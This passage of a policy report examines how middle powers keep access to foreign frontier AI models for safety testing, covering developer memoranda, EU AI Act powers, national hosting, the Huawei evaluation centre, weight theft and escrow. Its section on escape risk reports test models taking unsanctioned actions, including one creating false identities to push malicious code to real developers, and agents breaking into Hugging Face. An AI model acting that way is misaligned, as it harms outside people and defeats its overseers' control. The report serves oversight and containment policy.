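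A testing body without access is more like a food inspector whom a factory will not let in. The inspector can learn about the industry's usual faults at another factory, but cannot certify the first one's food. A national model might still give government departments something to use during an interruption, or give the host state a reason to negotiate, as Britain's weapons programme did in 1958.

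The analogy works better for models that testers use as tools. If a developer withdrew the model that grades transcripts in AISI's sabotage evaluation, AISI could switch to another, check its grades against human reviewers' grades, and continue testing. This is close to what the court did with its office software. An access inventory should therefore record whether each model is the subject of a test or a tool for running it, because the same supplier may provide both.

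Gupta also raises the possibility that a host state could have a provider slow a service down or quietly replace the best model with an older one, which has no clear parallel among the older cases. Ukraine knew at once that its satellite images had stopped, but a tester who unknowingly received a weaker model would get plausible results and might report that a dangerous system was safe. Regularly running a fixed set of tasks would help to catch this, provided the testers had recorded baseline scores while they still trusted their access.

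## Securing access by agreement or by law

A testing body can use baseline scores to detect that a developer or host state has changed its access, but not to prevent the change. To reduce the risk of such changes, a middle power can make agreements with developers or with the host state, or pass a law requiring developers to supply their models. The June 2026 order is the hardest case for all of these, because a developer cannot lawfully honour a contract or a foreign law when its host state forbids it.

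### Memoranda with developers

Britain has published memoranda of understanding with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three set out what the parties intend to do, and are expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

The firmest promise of access is in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Google DeepMind agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information about capabilities and emerging risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define priority access or mention access before release, a version without safeguards, or a number of days. Google DeepMind could supply a filtered model the day before launch and still claim to have complied. The signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so Google DeepMind's London headquarters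 would not exempt the arrangement from American export law.

Anthropic promised less in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The company and AISI will continue their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks, but Anthropic does not commit to supplying any model. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is even looser on testing, under which cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

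Neither the Google DeepMind and Anthropic memoranda nor the OpenAI memorandum's section on AISI includes a notice period or a right to finish tests already under way. Anthropic therefore did not break any promise in its published memorandum when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

AISI's access agreements with the major developers are not public and may contain firmer terms. If Anthropic's agreement includes a notice period, AISI still did not get Mythos 5.1 before customers did. AISI also has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' reasoning. Joint research gives a developer a practical reason to keep working with AISI, but it does not entitle AISI to the developer's next model.

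A better agreement would list the functions testers need and the number of working days for each, both copied from the access inventory. It would also set a notice period, allow testers to finish work they have started, and let them keep their transcripts. The developer should have to give a written reason whenever it withholds a model, including whether its government asked it to. This would be a small burden on the developer, and with such a term in place in September, AISI might have learned weeks earlier whom it needed to negotiate with.

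A binding contract would help if the developer withdrew access for commercial reasons. A court could award compensation, though probably too late for the testers to examine the model before release. If there were another order like June's, the contract could only settle in advance who kept the data and how soon testing would restart.

### What an agreement with the host state should contain

Only the American government can exempt a foreign tester from an American export order. Agreements among middle powers cannot do this, though they have other uses. Under a memorandum of May 2026, the British and Australian testing bodies aim to share expertise on AI risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia could learn from the British body's methods and findings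 during an interruption, but could not count on using its models.

The draft clauses below show what an agreement with the United States would need to cover. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Draft clause | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Named testers | Export controls on AI models do not apply to supply for evaluation by the bodies listed in the annex, including their staff of any nationality. | Anthropic could lawfully have kept supplying AISI in June |
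| Minimum notice | A government gives a listed body 30 days' notice before restricting its access. In an emergency, it gives its reasons and an expected end date within 24 hours. | AISI could have planned around the June interruption |
| Tests under way | A listed body may finish any evaluation it has begun, for up to 60 days. | AISI could have finished testing Fable 5's original safeguards |
| Informal requests | Asking a developer to withhold a model from a listed body counts as a restriction. | The September request would have required notice and reasons |
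| Host state's own review | The host state may test a model first, for no more than five working days. | The September delay would have had a limit |
| Other disputes | Neither government may suspend these terms because of an unrelated disagreement. | Guards against trade disputes; neither 2026 interruption arose from one |

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of American organisations, which is close to what the first clause would do. An agreement would extend such a list to allied testing bodies and put it in place before an emergency. This arrangement would also be practical for Anthropic, which could not check every user's nationality in June but could easily identify a single government account.

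The clause on the host state's review could leave Britain no time to test a model before its release, because some testers have had less than a week and the American head start would be five working days. Britain would need to ask for simultaneous access, or for developers to supply models earlier. In return, it could offer to report serious findings to American officials at once and to delay publishing them until the developer had fixed the fault.

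AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, offers a precedent for a wider exemption. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, explains that Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence trade without licences. Merchant wants the United States to recognise Australia as a trusted destination for frontier models on the same basis.

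An exemption for a whole country is much harder to grant than one for a testing body, because it covers every company and individual who might leak a model's capabilities or copy its answers. If the exemption covered only a list of named testers, Washington would need to trust a few hundred people working in secure conditions. This narrower exemption would not help Australian businesses, which are Merchant's main concern, but it would be enough to keep the tests running.

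American officials can revoke an exemption in a regulation or a political declaration more easily than they can leave a treaty like the 1958 nuclear agreement. Any version of the agreement would probably include a national security exception, which the government could have invoked in June. The clauses on notice, reasons and unfinished tests are therefore worth having even if the exemption fails.

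### What a middle power can offer in return

Merchant proposes that Australia negotiate with three parties at once: the American government, the leading developers and the American companies that run data centres. Australia would first complete a technology agreement with Washington that names access to frontier AI as a priority. It would then seek memoranda under which developers give the Australian government models as capable as those they supply at home, and as promptly. Finally, it would make data-centre approvals depend on promises about capacity, price and continuity of service.

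Australia would pay for these terms with assets the United States lacks:

- **Minerals.** China carries out about 90% of the world's rare earth processing and produces 98% of its gallium, a metal used in making chips. The United States wants processed materials from elsewhere, because raw ore alone doesn't solve its problem. Merchant finds Australia's expected share of non-Chinese supply large enough to bargain with only for neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in magnets. Gallium could join them if Australia builds a second refinery, at Pinjarra.
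- **Energy and data-centre sites.** New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, while Australia has land and strong sunlight. Simply running models for customers in the region would give Australia little influence, since American cloud companies have disclosed larger commitments in India (US$36.2 billion) and Japan (US$18.1 billion) than in Australia (US$16.5 billion). Merchant therefore suggests hosting the computers that train new American models.
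- **Testing.** The Australian AI Safety Institute has only A$7.5 million a year, a small fraction of AISI's budget. Merchant would limit it to national security tests, where Australia's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and its cyber expertise count for more than its budget.

Merchant argues that Australia should become so useful that cutting it off would harm American interests. Merchant does not suggest threatening to withhold any of these assets, arguing that a threat from a close ally would destroy the trust that makes them valuable.

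The commentary in The Strategist expressed doubt that trading minerals or other assets would secure reliable access, and Merchant's own evidence gives that doubt some support. The US–UK technology agreement was tied to progress on unrelated trade issues, which let Washington suspend it as a penalty, so Merchant wants Australia's agreement to stand alone. But Australia obtained its opening for a technology deal in October 2025 alongside agreements on minerals and defence. If Australia uses minerals to win access, it may be difficult to protect that access in a later dispute over minerals.

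Another difficulty is that a refinery or a large data centre takes years to build, so it cannot help a testing body that loses access next month. Once built, American-owned equipment would at least be expensive to abandon. Australian law would also apply to it, but Merchant accepts that there is no guarantee Australia would prevail if American law required the operator to stop a service.

A testing body needs far less access than a whole economy, so a government already negotiating over minerals or energy could add the clauses on testing without conceding much more. Britain has less to offer in land and energy, and Merchant notes its high electricity costs and shortage of sites. Britain's strongest asset is probably AISI, which has found weaknesses that American officials would want to know about.

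### Leicht's case for layered import deals

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht starts from the view that middle powers cannot build frontier models and should stop trying. The paper recommends that their governments negotiate long-term framework agreements with several developers and cloud companies, covering both their own use and that of private firms. It argues that ordinary customer accounts are not enough, because young companies keep changing their prices, products and conditions. Under its proposal, governments would combine data centres at home with computing bought from other countries.

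The layers address three risks. A supplier may raise its prices or offer a worse version, so governments should avoid software that works with only one developer's models, which would prevent customers from switching. If suppliers run short of computing power and serve other customers first, contracts with data centres in several countries spread the risk. The most serious risk is a complete cut-off, which Leicht thinks no importer can wholly avoid. Governments can limit the damage by running essential services on secure national computers and by keeping a weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies.

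Using local data centres and several cloud companies protects access to a testing body's tools better than access to the models it tests. A copy of Mythos 5 running in a Norwegian data centre would still be Anthropic's model, and the June order applied to foreign customers wherever the servers were. Buying from more cloud companies would not have given AISI permission to use the model.

### How EU law lets the Commission demand a model

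The EU's binding evaluation duty is unusual. Across the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, including foreign ones that place models on the EU market. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 set out the process:

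1. **The Commission asks for information.** It can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer.
2. **The AI Office decides to evaluate the model.** It can do so if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
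3. **The Commission requests access.** It can ask for access through the interface that software uses to send the model requests, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. It must state its reasons, the period for access and the fines for refusal. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the work.
4. **The Commission acts on the result.** It can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

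A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3% figure is higher. The same maximum applies to developers that supply false information or ignore an order to restrict a model. Developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

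The Act mentions source code but not safeguards-off versions, training snapshots or the model's full reasoning. The phrase about other technical means could cover them, though a developer might argue that a request exceeds what the evaluation needs. The Commission would therefore benefit from the same detailed inventory as any other tester.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can demand access to a model that is not yet on the market. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Read literally, this means the Commission cannot demand access to a model that a developer is still testing, even if the model has already caused harm outside the laboratory. Lawyers on the other side cite other parts of the Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk,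 which can happen before release. Under the preamble, developers should also evaluate such models before first placing them on the market. These provisions suggest that some duties begin before release, but they do not clearly give the Commission a right to test the model then.

This is the Act's most important uncertainty for a testing body, because AISI lost pre-release access in September. Restricted releases raise a similar problem. A developer that supplies a model to a few vetted European companies has probably placed it on the EU market, but the Commission has a much weaker claim if only American partners receive the model.

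The Commission holds these powers, so ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 did not test them. The wait does show that a public body does not get access to a model just by being in the EU.

### When two governments' laws conflict

If the Commission requested a model that an American order forbade the developer to supply, the developer would have to break one law or the other. The EU fine could be very large, but wilful breaches of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and the developer's managers and computers are mostly in the United States. The developer would almost certainly obey the American order and argue in Europe that it could not comply with the Commission's request.

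Experience with sanctions supports this prediction. In 2018 the EU updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left a major Iranian gas project anyway. If a European company would not risk its American business for the sake of an EU law, an American developer is even less likely to.

Legal compulsion is more useful when the White House asks a developer informally to withhold a model, since the developer is free to refuse. A company facing a fine in Europe could reply that it had no lawful way to withhold the model from the Commission. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that developers could instead ask the American administration for help whenever an EU rule became burdensome, and that European governments would fear retaliation. On that view, the Commission's powers would be weakest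 when a developer most wanted to resist them.

Leicht's objection concerns rules that constrain how companies develop models. A request to test a released model burdens a developer much less than a demand to change it, so it may provoke less resistance. The Commission's powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it does.

### Britain's debate over compulsory testing

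Britain has no equivalent of these powers, although Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to legislate. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the party's commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues that the dangers behind this promise were hypothetical in 2024 but that models such as Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, have since made them real.

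Pressure in Parliament grew during 2026. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond asked for the government's assessment of the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026). On 4 September the chair of a parliamentary science committee wrote to ministers about a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, the chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Days later the press reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

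Outside Parliament, critics of the voluntary system drew different lessons from the withheld model. Keegan McBride called a strategy relying on AISI beyond two years "unserious", predicting that American companies would share less. The October reversal is evidence against this prediction for now, but AISI's access still depends on American consent. Miles Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent", and the precedent remains after the request has ended, because developers now know that they can launch a major model without AISI. Ed Newton-Rex wanted mandatory testing because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", TNW reported. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, which suggests that access could easily become part of an unrelated dispute.

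On 29 November, AISI's directors gave ministers a stronger reason to act when they wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

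On 30 November, Burnham presented AISI's conclusions to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. That day the government published his two-page letter to the committee (Burnham, 2026) in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that Burnham wants governments to agree on during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

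The official account of Burnham's statement includes no plan to make such checks compulsory in Britain. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and promised to open AISI's expertise to other countries. The government has put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defence. The money will pay for more testers and equipment, but it does not give AISI a right of access to any model.

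If ministers legislate, copying the EU's powers would leave Britain with the same doubt about whether those powers cover unreleased models. Ministers could avoid this by barring developers from offering a frontier model in Britain until AISI had been able to test it for a fixed number of days. Because the duty would depend on the British launch, a developer could not escape it by calling its earlier work research.

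Such a law would not have restored AISI's access on 12 June, but it could have helped on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that AISI is not known to have examined before the relaunch. If the law covered major changes as well as new models, Anthropic would have had to show AISI those safeguards before resuming sales in Britain. The same rule would have given Anthropic a legal reason to resist the September request. But if Washington insisted, British hospitals, banks and companies would have to wait for the new model while their American competitors used it.

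## Hosting foreign models on national soil for testing

An agreement or a law can oblige a developer to supply a model, but a closed model normally stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. National hosting would put a copy on computers that the testing state controls on its own soil. For a closed model, this requires the developer's consent, and the state where the developer is based may also have to agree.

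In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The legal authority behind the rule remained, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under a similar letter, a developer's London office could not give a model to AISI, which is also in London.

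### What hosting consists of

The developer would encrypt the weights before delivering them, so a thief who copied the disks could not use the weights without the key. The machines need the key to run the model, but some modern processors can decrypt data inside a protected area of memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. Before receiving the key, these processors can also prove to whoever holds it that they are running approved software.

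Whoever holds the key decides whether the model runs. If the developer holds the key and the machines need a new one every day, testing stops within a day of the developer's refusal, so a copy in London protects testing little better than a customer account does. If the testing body holds a permanent key, the developer cannot switch the model off remotely. A compromise would be a key that lasts 60 days, the time the draft agreement above allows for finishing a test.

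Under American export regulations, sending securely encrypted software to a friendly country generally does not count as an export, but handing over the key requires the same permission as handing over the unencrypted software. A developer could therefore store encrypted weights in Britain well in advance, and the US government could still forbid the developer to unlock them.

The administrators of the machines can install software, read logs and turn off the power. If they work for the developer, they may also see what the testers ask. A government testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might not want a foreign company to have the test questions.

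Updates would consist of new weights, filters and versions of the software that runs the model. A hosted copy keeps working without them, but it soon stops being the model that customers use. Hosting therefore protects work on a model the testing body already has, but it does not secure access to the next one.

Testers need to take transcripts and results out of the building, while the developer needs to be sure that the weights stay inside. The agreement should specify who checks outgoing files and which files the testers may keep. It must also specify the kinds of access listed in the inventory, because the developer can still supply a hosted model with its filters on and its reasoning hidden.

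### The computers a large model needs

The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so an open-weight model has to serve as the example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

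The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the size of each one, so 2.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each take up 2,800 gigabytes. The calculation uses Nvidia's H200 processor, which has about 140 gigabytes of memory according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The table's figures are for an operator that keeps 30% of each processor's memory free for the text the model is working on and buys servers with eight processors each.

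| Space per parameter | Memory for the weights | Processors for the weights alone | Processors with 30% of memory free | Processors in whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 40 | 58 | 64 |
| 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 20 | 29 | 32 |
| 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 10 | 15 | 16 |

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves money but can slightly change the model's answers, so testers should use the same precision as the developer's own service. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because any weight might be needed for the next piece.

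One copy can handle several conversations at once, though long tasks use up the free memory quickly. To run a task ten times in parallel on separate copies, a testing body would need 320 processors at 8 bits. A model twice the size would double every figure in the table.

These are modest numbers for a government. The South Korean company SK Telecom used up to 1,536 H200s to train a national model with 519 billion parameters, and a single 8-bit copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 2% of that number. Hardware is unlikely to prevent a middle power from hosting a frontier model for testing. Getting the developer's consent and securing the building are harder.

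### Three versions and how each could be stopped

The easiest option to set up is a foreign cloud region, a group of data centres that an American cloud company runs inside the testing state. The testing body rents the model there as a service. Its data stays in the country, but American companies still control the model and the machines. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to provide data they store abroad, as Chatham House explains. That data could include the testing body's transcripts.

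In a developer-run sealed facility, the developer's local subsidiary owns a secure building, employs the staff and keeps the keys. The government vets the staff, and testers work inside or through a restricted connection. This could give testers closer access to the model than an ordinary service does. But the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would have barred the facility's British staff from using the models there. The exemption two weeks later would have let them return to Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

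In a facility run by the testing body, the government owns the machines, employs the administrators and holds the key to the model's weights. It could keep running the model even if the developer and the developer's home state both objected. Developers have the most reason to refuse this arrangement, and none of Britain's published memoranda includes a commitment to give AISI a copy of a model's weights.

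| Version | How the developer could stop it | How the host state could stop it | What testers would probably keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud region | Close the account; remove or replace the model | Order the developer or the cloud company to end the service | Transcripts saved elsewhere |
| Developer-run sealed facility | Let the keys expire; withdraw staff; delay deliveries; close the building | Forbid the developer to give foreigners access, including its local staff; block updates | Results, and any files the agreement lets them take out |
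| Facility run by the testing body | Withhold new versions and technical help; end the licence to use the model | Block the first delivery, the key or later updates; restrict spare processors; put pressure on the government | The current model, while the key and the machines last |

The last row separates what testers could do from what they would be allowed to do. If the developer ended the licence, testers could still run the model, but a government that used it anyway would be unlikely to receive another model.

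### The Huawei centre as a precedent

Britain has long experience of a testing centre that a foreign company, China's Huawei, ran for the government's benefit. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in Huawei telecoms equipment used in British networks.

Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). The staff were Huawei employees, but they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get. The managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020.

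A parliamentary committee was uneasy about this arrangement and recommended in 2013 that GCHQ employ the staff. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, rejected the idea. It argued that Huawei employees could get full access to the company's products, code and engineers, whereas Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would hinder outsiders. The government instead gave GCHQ the lead in senior appointments and set up an oversight board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

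That argument would also favour a developer-run facility for AI, since testers often need help from the developer's engineers. The Huawei centre's experience shows why the testers must also check what they receive. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) reports that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code, the human-readable form of a program. The company delivered full sets by the end of 2017.

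The centre also could not build the exact software that Huawei shipped from the source code. Without that match, inspectors could not prove that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. In a trial with four products, Huawei and the centre achieved a match for one. By the end of 2019 they had achieved it for eight product versions.

An AI testing body would face a similar problem. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it, but not that the developer's customers are using the same file. Testers could put the same questions to the hosted copy and the public service and compare the answers, allowing for differences in their filters.

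The oversight board became more critical over time. In 2015 it was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, but from 2018 it offered only "limited assurance". The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber security, did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. In 2019 British officials delayed telling Huawei the full details of one weakness so that network operators could protect themselves first.

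This is good evidence that a company can pay for a testing centre without controlling its findings. Huawei had a strong reason to tolerate the criticism, though, because it needed British approval to keep selling its equipment. An American AI developer does not currently need AISI's approval to sell a model in Britain.

### How American sanctions weakened the centre

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, including the evaluation centre. The listing delayed some purchases and transfers of testing tools, but the centre kept to its schedule that year.

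An American rule of 15 May 2020 did more damage. The American government aimed it at Huawei's chip supply, but it restricted items that anyone had made with controlled American technology and appeared to cover transfers inside Huawei itself. The NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send affected equipment, designs or software to the centre, so the rule also stopped an American ally from inspecting Huawei's products.

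Huawei and the British government solved the legal problem by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) calls this the only option that would keep the centre working. The move took effect on 1 November 2020, five and a half months after the rule. A similar move would not have helped in June 2026, because the order against Anthropic covered all foreign organisations, whoever owned them.

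The sanctions also changed the products, a problem that reorganising the centre could not solve. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips, or around new tools that did not use American technology. The NCSC expected it to be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the result. The centre would have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the equipment, so it could cover fewer products.

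The NCSC therefore advised networks not to use the redesigned 5G equipment, and in July 2020 the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huaweis overall security practices* reports that the NCSC attributed the decision to the American sanctions, not to an inability to manage the security risk.

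The June order also led to changes in Fable 5, which returned with new safeguards. A hosted copy of the original would have let AISI finish its tests, but on a version that was no longer sold.

The centre issued 30 reports in 2020, despite the sanctions and the pandemic. The same annual report records two smaller weaknesses that an AI agreement could avoid. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, although the board found no effect on the work. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. A hosting agreement should set delivery dates and let the testing body alone choose what to examine.

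Public oversight later declined. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had stopped publishing the annual reports after 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government closed the oversight committee in June 2024 and said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

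### The risk of theft

Developers object to hosting mainly because every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another place to attack. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters and without the developer's knowledge, and no later order could recover the stolen copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for judging this risk in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five security levels names the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

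- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who attack whatever looks easy.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

Each level builds on the one below it. The lower levels rely mostly on good ordinary security, while the higher ones also need measures such as isolated networks, specialised hardware and strict limits on who can enter the building. RAND expected level 5 to take years of work and help from national security agencies.

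A developer can reasonably insist that a hosting facility be at least as secure as its own sites at home, because a thief will choose the weaker site. A government may find some of this easier than a company does, because it already has secure buildings, vetted staff and intelligence agencies that know how foreign states attack. But a testing body that cannot recruit enough cleared administrators should not accept the weights, and the Huawei centre's overseers warned every year that suitable specialists were hard to find.

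The size of the weights offers some protection. If the only connection out of the building carried one megabyte a second, sending out 2,800 gigabytes of weights would take 32 days, which would give guards time to notice. Test results are much smaller. iTnews reports that a set of about 40,000 past AISI transcripts contains close to four million messages. Even at a generous 10 kilobytes per message, they would total 40 gigabytes and take about 11 hours to send. A slow connection would therefore hardly inconvenience testers, though it would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

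Hurel and colleagues divide security measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. A hosting agreement could do the same, so that neither side assumes the other is monitoring the connection.

### The risk of escape during testing

A tester must also show that the model cannot act on the outside world during a test. AISI failed to ensure this in July 2026. iTnews reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 test runs on simulated corporate networks. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The developers' filters were off for both models.

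In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise. It created false identities and pushed to get malicious code accepted. Its written reasoning shows that it thought its surroundings were probably real, yet it still treated these people as targets. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Staff stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of an alert from AISI's security monitoring. That hour does not include any time the models spent acting outside the test before the alert. The institute then searched its past transcripts for similar behaviour and said it would add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests.

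A developer could cite the incident as a reason not to send its weights to AISI. But developers have had failures too. The models that broke into Hugging Face that month came from an environment OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski describe containment as a discipline that any organisation can practise on its own computers without owning a frontier model. A testing body can therefore build a record of safe testing on open-weight models before it asks for a closed one.

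Hosting could make some tests safer. If the model is in the same building, testers can disconnect the whole exercise from the internet, whereas testing a model on a developer's servers requires at least one outside connection. Disconnecting would make the tests somewhat less realistic, since many agents normally search the web as they work.

Hosting also adds a danger, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would be close to its own weights. The simulated networks should run on separate machines with no route to the ones that store the model, and an outside auditor should check this regularly. The Huawei audits would not be a sufficient template, because Ernst & Young examined the centre's independence but not physical access or the security of its computers.

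### What a national facility would still depend on

Hosting a foreign model on national soil removes one kind of dependence but leaves others. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed projects meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that building national data centres to avoid American cloud companies only shifts the exposure to another layer of American technology.

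Brookings (2026) similarly finds that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications. It recommends that governments map their dependencies at each layer and spread them among several suppliers and partners. Chatham House is somewhat more positive about domestic data centres, which it thinks bring partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them.

The layer matters to a testing body because some suppliers can stop its work much faster than others. A developer can close an account in minutes, but a ban on selling processors leaves the ones a government already owns running until they fail or become too slow for new models. Such a ban would quickly affect a national economy, which needs many thousands of processors and keeps adding more, while a testing body that needs a few dozen can buy spares in advance.

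Before the American sanctions, Huawei stockpiled components and told the British government that it could set aside enough equipment and spares to meet two British networks' expected needs for five years. The stockpile extended the supply of equipment that Huawei had already designed, but it could not supply the next generation.

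## Placing model weights in escrow

A developer that will not give its weights to a testing body might agree to leave a copy with a third party, called an escrow agent, which releases it only if agreed conditions are met. Until then, the testing body uses the developer's normal service. No developer or government is publicly known to have set up escrow of a frontier model for a testing body, so the available evidence comes from ordinary software, where companies have used escrow for decades.

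### How ordinary software escrow works

A company that licenses software usually receives only the form that a computer runs. Its engineers would need the source code to correct or update the program, but the supplier keeps that secret. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a guide from a British society of technology lawyers, describes escrow as a way to reconcile the customer's need for the code with the supplier's interest in secrecy. The supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, along with instructions for rebuilding the program and details of any other software needed, and updates the deposit for each new version. The customer can ask for checks that the deposit is complete. The contract sets out when the agent must release the deposit and what the customer may then do with it.

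According to Out-Law News (2010), the standard contract of NCC Group, a large British escrow agent, had four release events: the supplier goes out of business, chooses to stop trading, fails to maintain the software, or sells the rights to a company that does not take over the escrow obligations. Suppliers want fewer release events than customers do. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) says these events are often the most contentious point in the negotiations.

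If the supplier does not object to a request for release, the customer gets the deposit. If it does object, the agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge, according to Iron Mountain's *IDG research*, an interview with two specialists in the field. Disputes seem to be rare, since NCC Group's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) says that only 0.688% of releases over two decades went to arbitration. But many of the suppliers involved had failed and had little reason to object. A developer under an export order would still be in business and would almost certainly object.

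### How often customers need a deposit and can use it

In 2008 NCC Group's escrow director said that the company released no more than about 50 deposits a year from 8,000 agreements, or roughly 0.6%. Releases rose by 150% in 2009, during the recession, which would mean about 125. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, cited the small number of releases as one reason escrow might be unnecessary. NCC Group compares escrow to insurance, which people buy hoping never to claim. Neither view helps a testing body much, because these releases mostly followed business failures and can't be used to estimate how often governments will cut off AI models.

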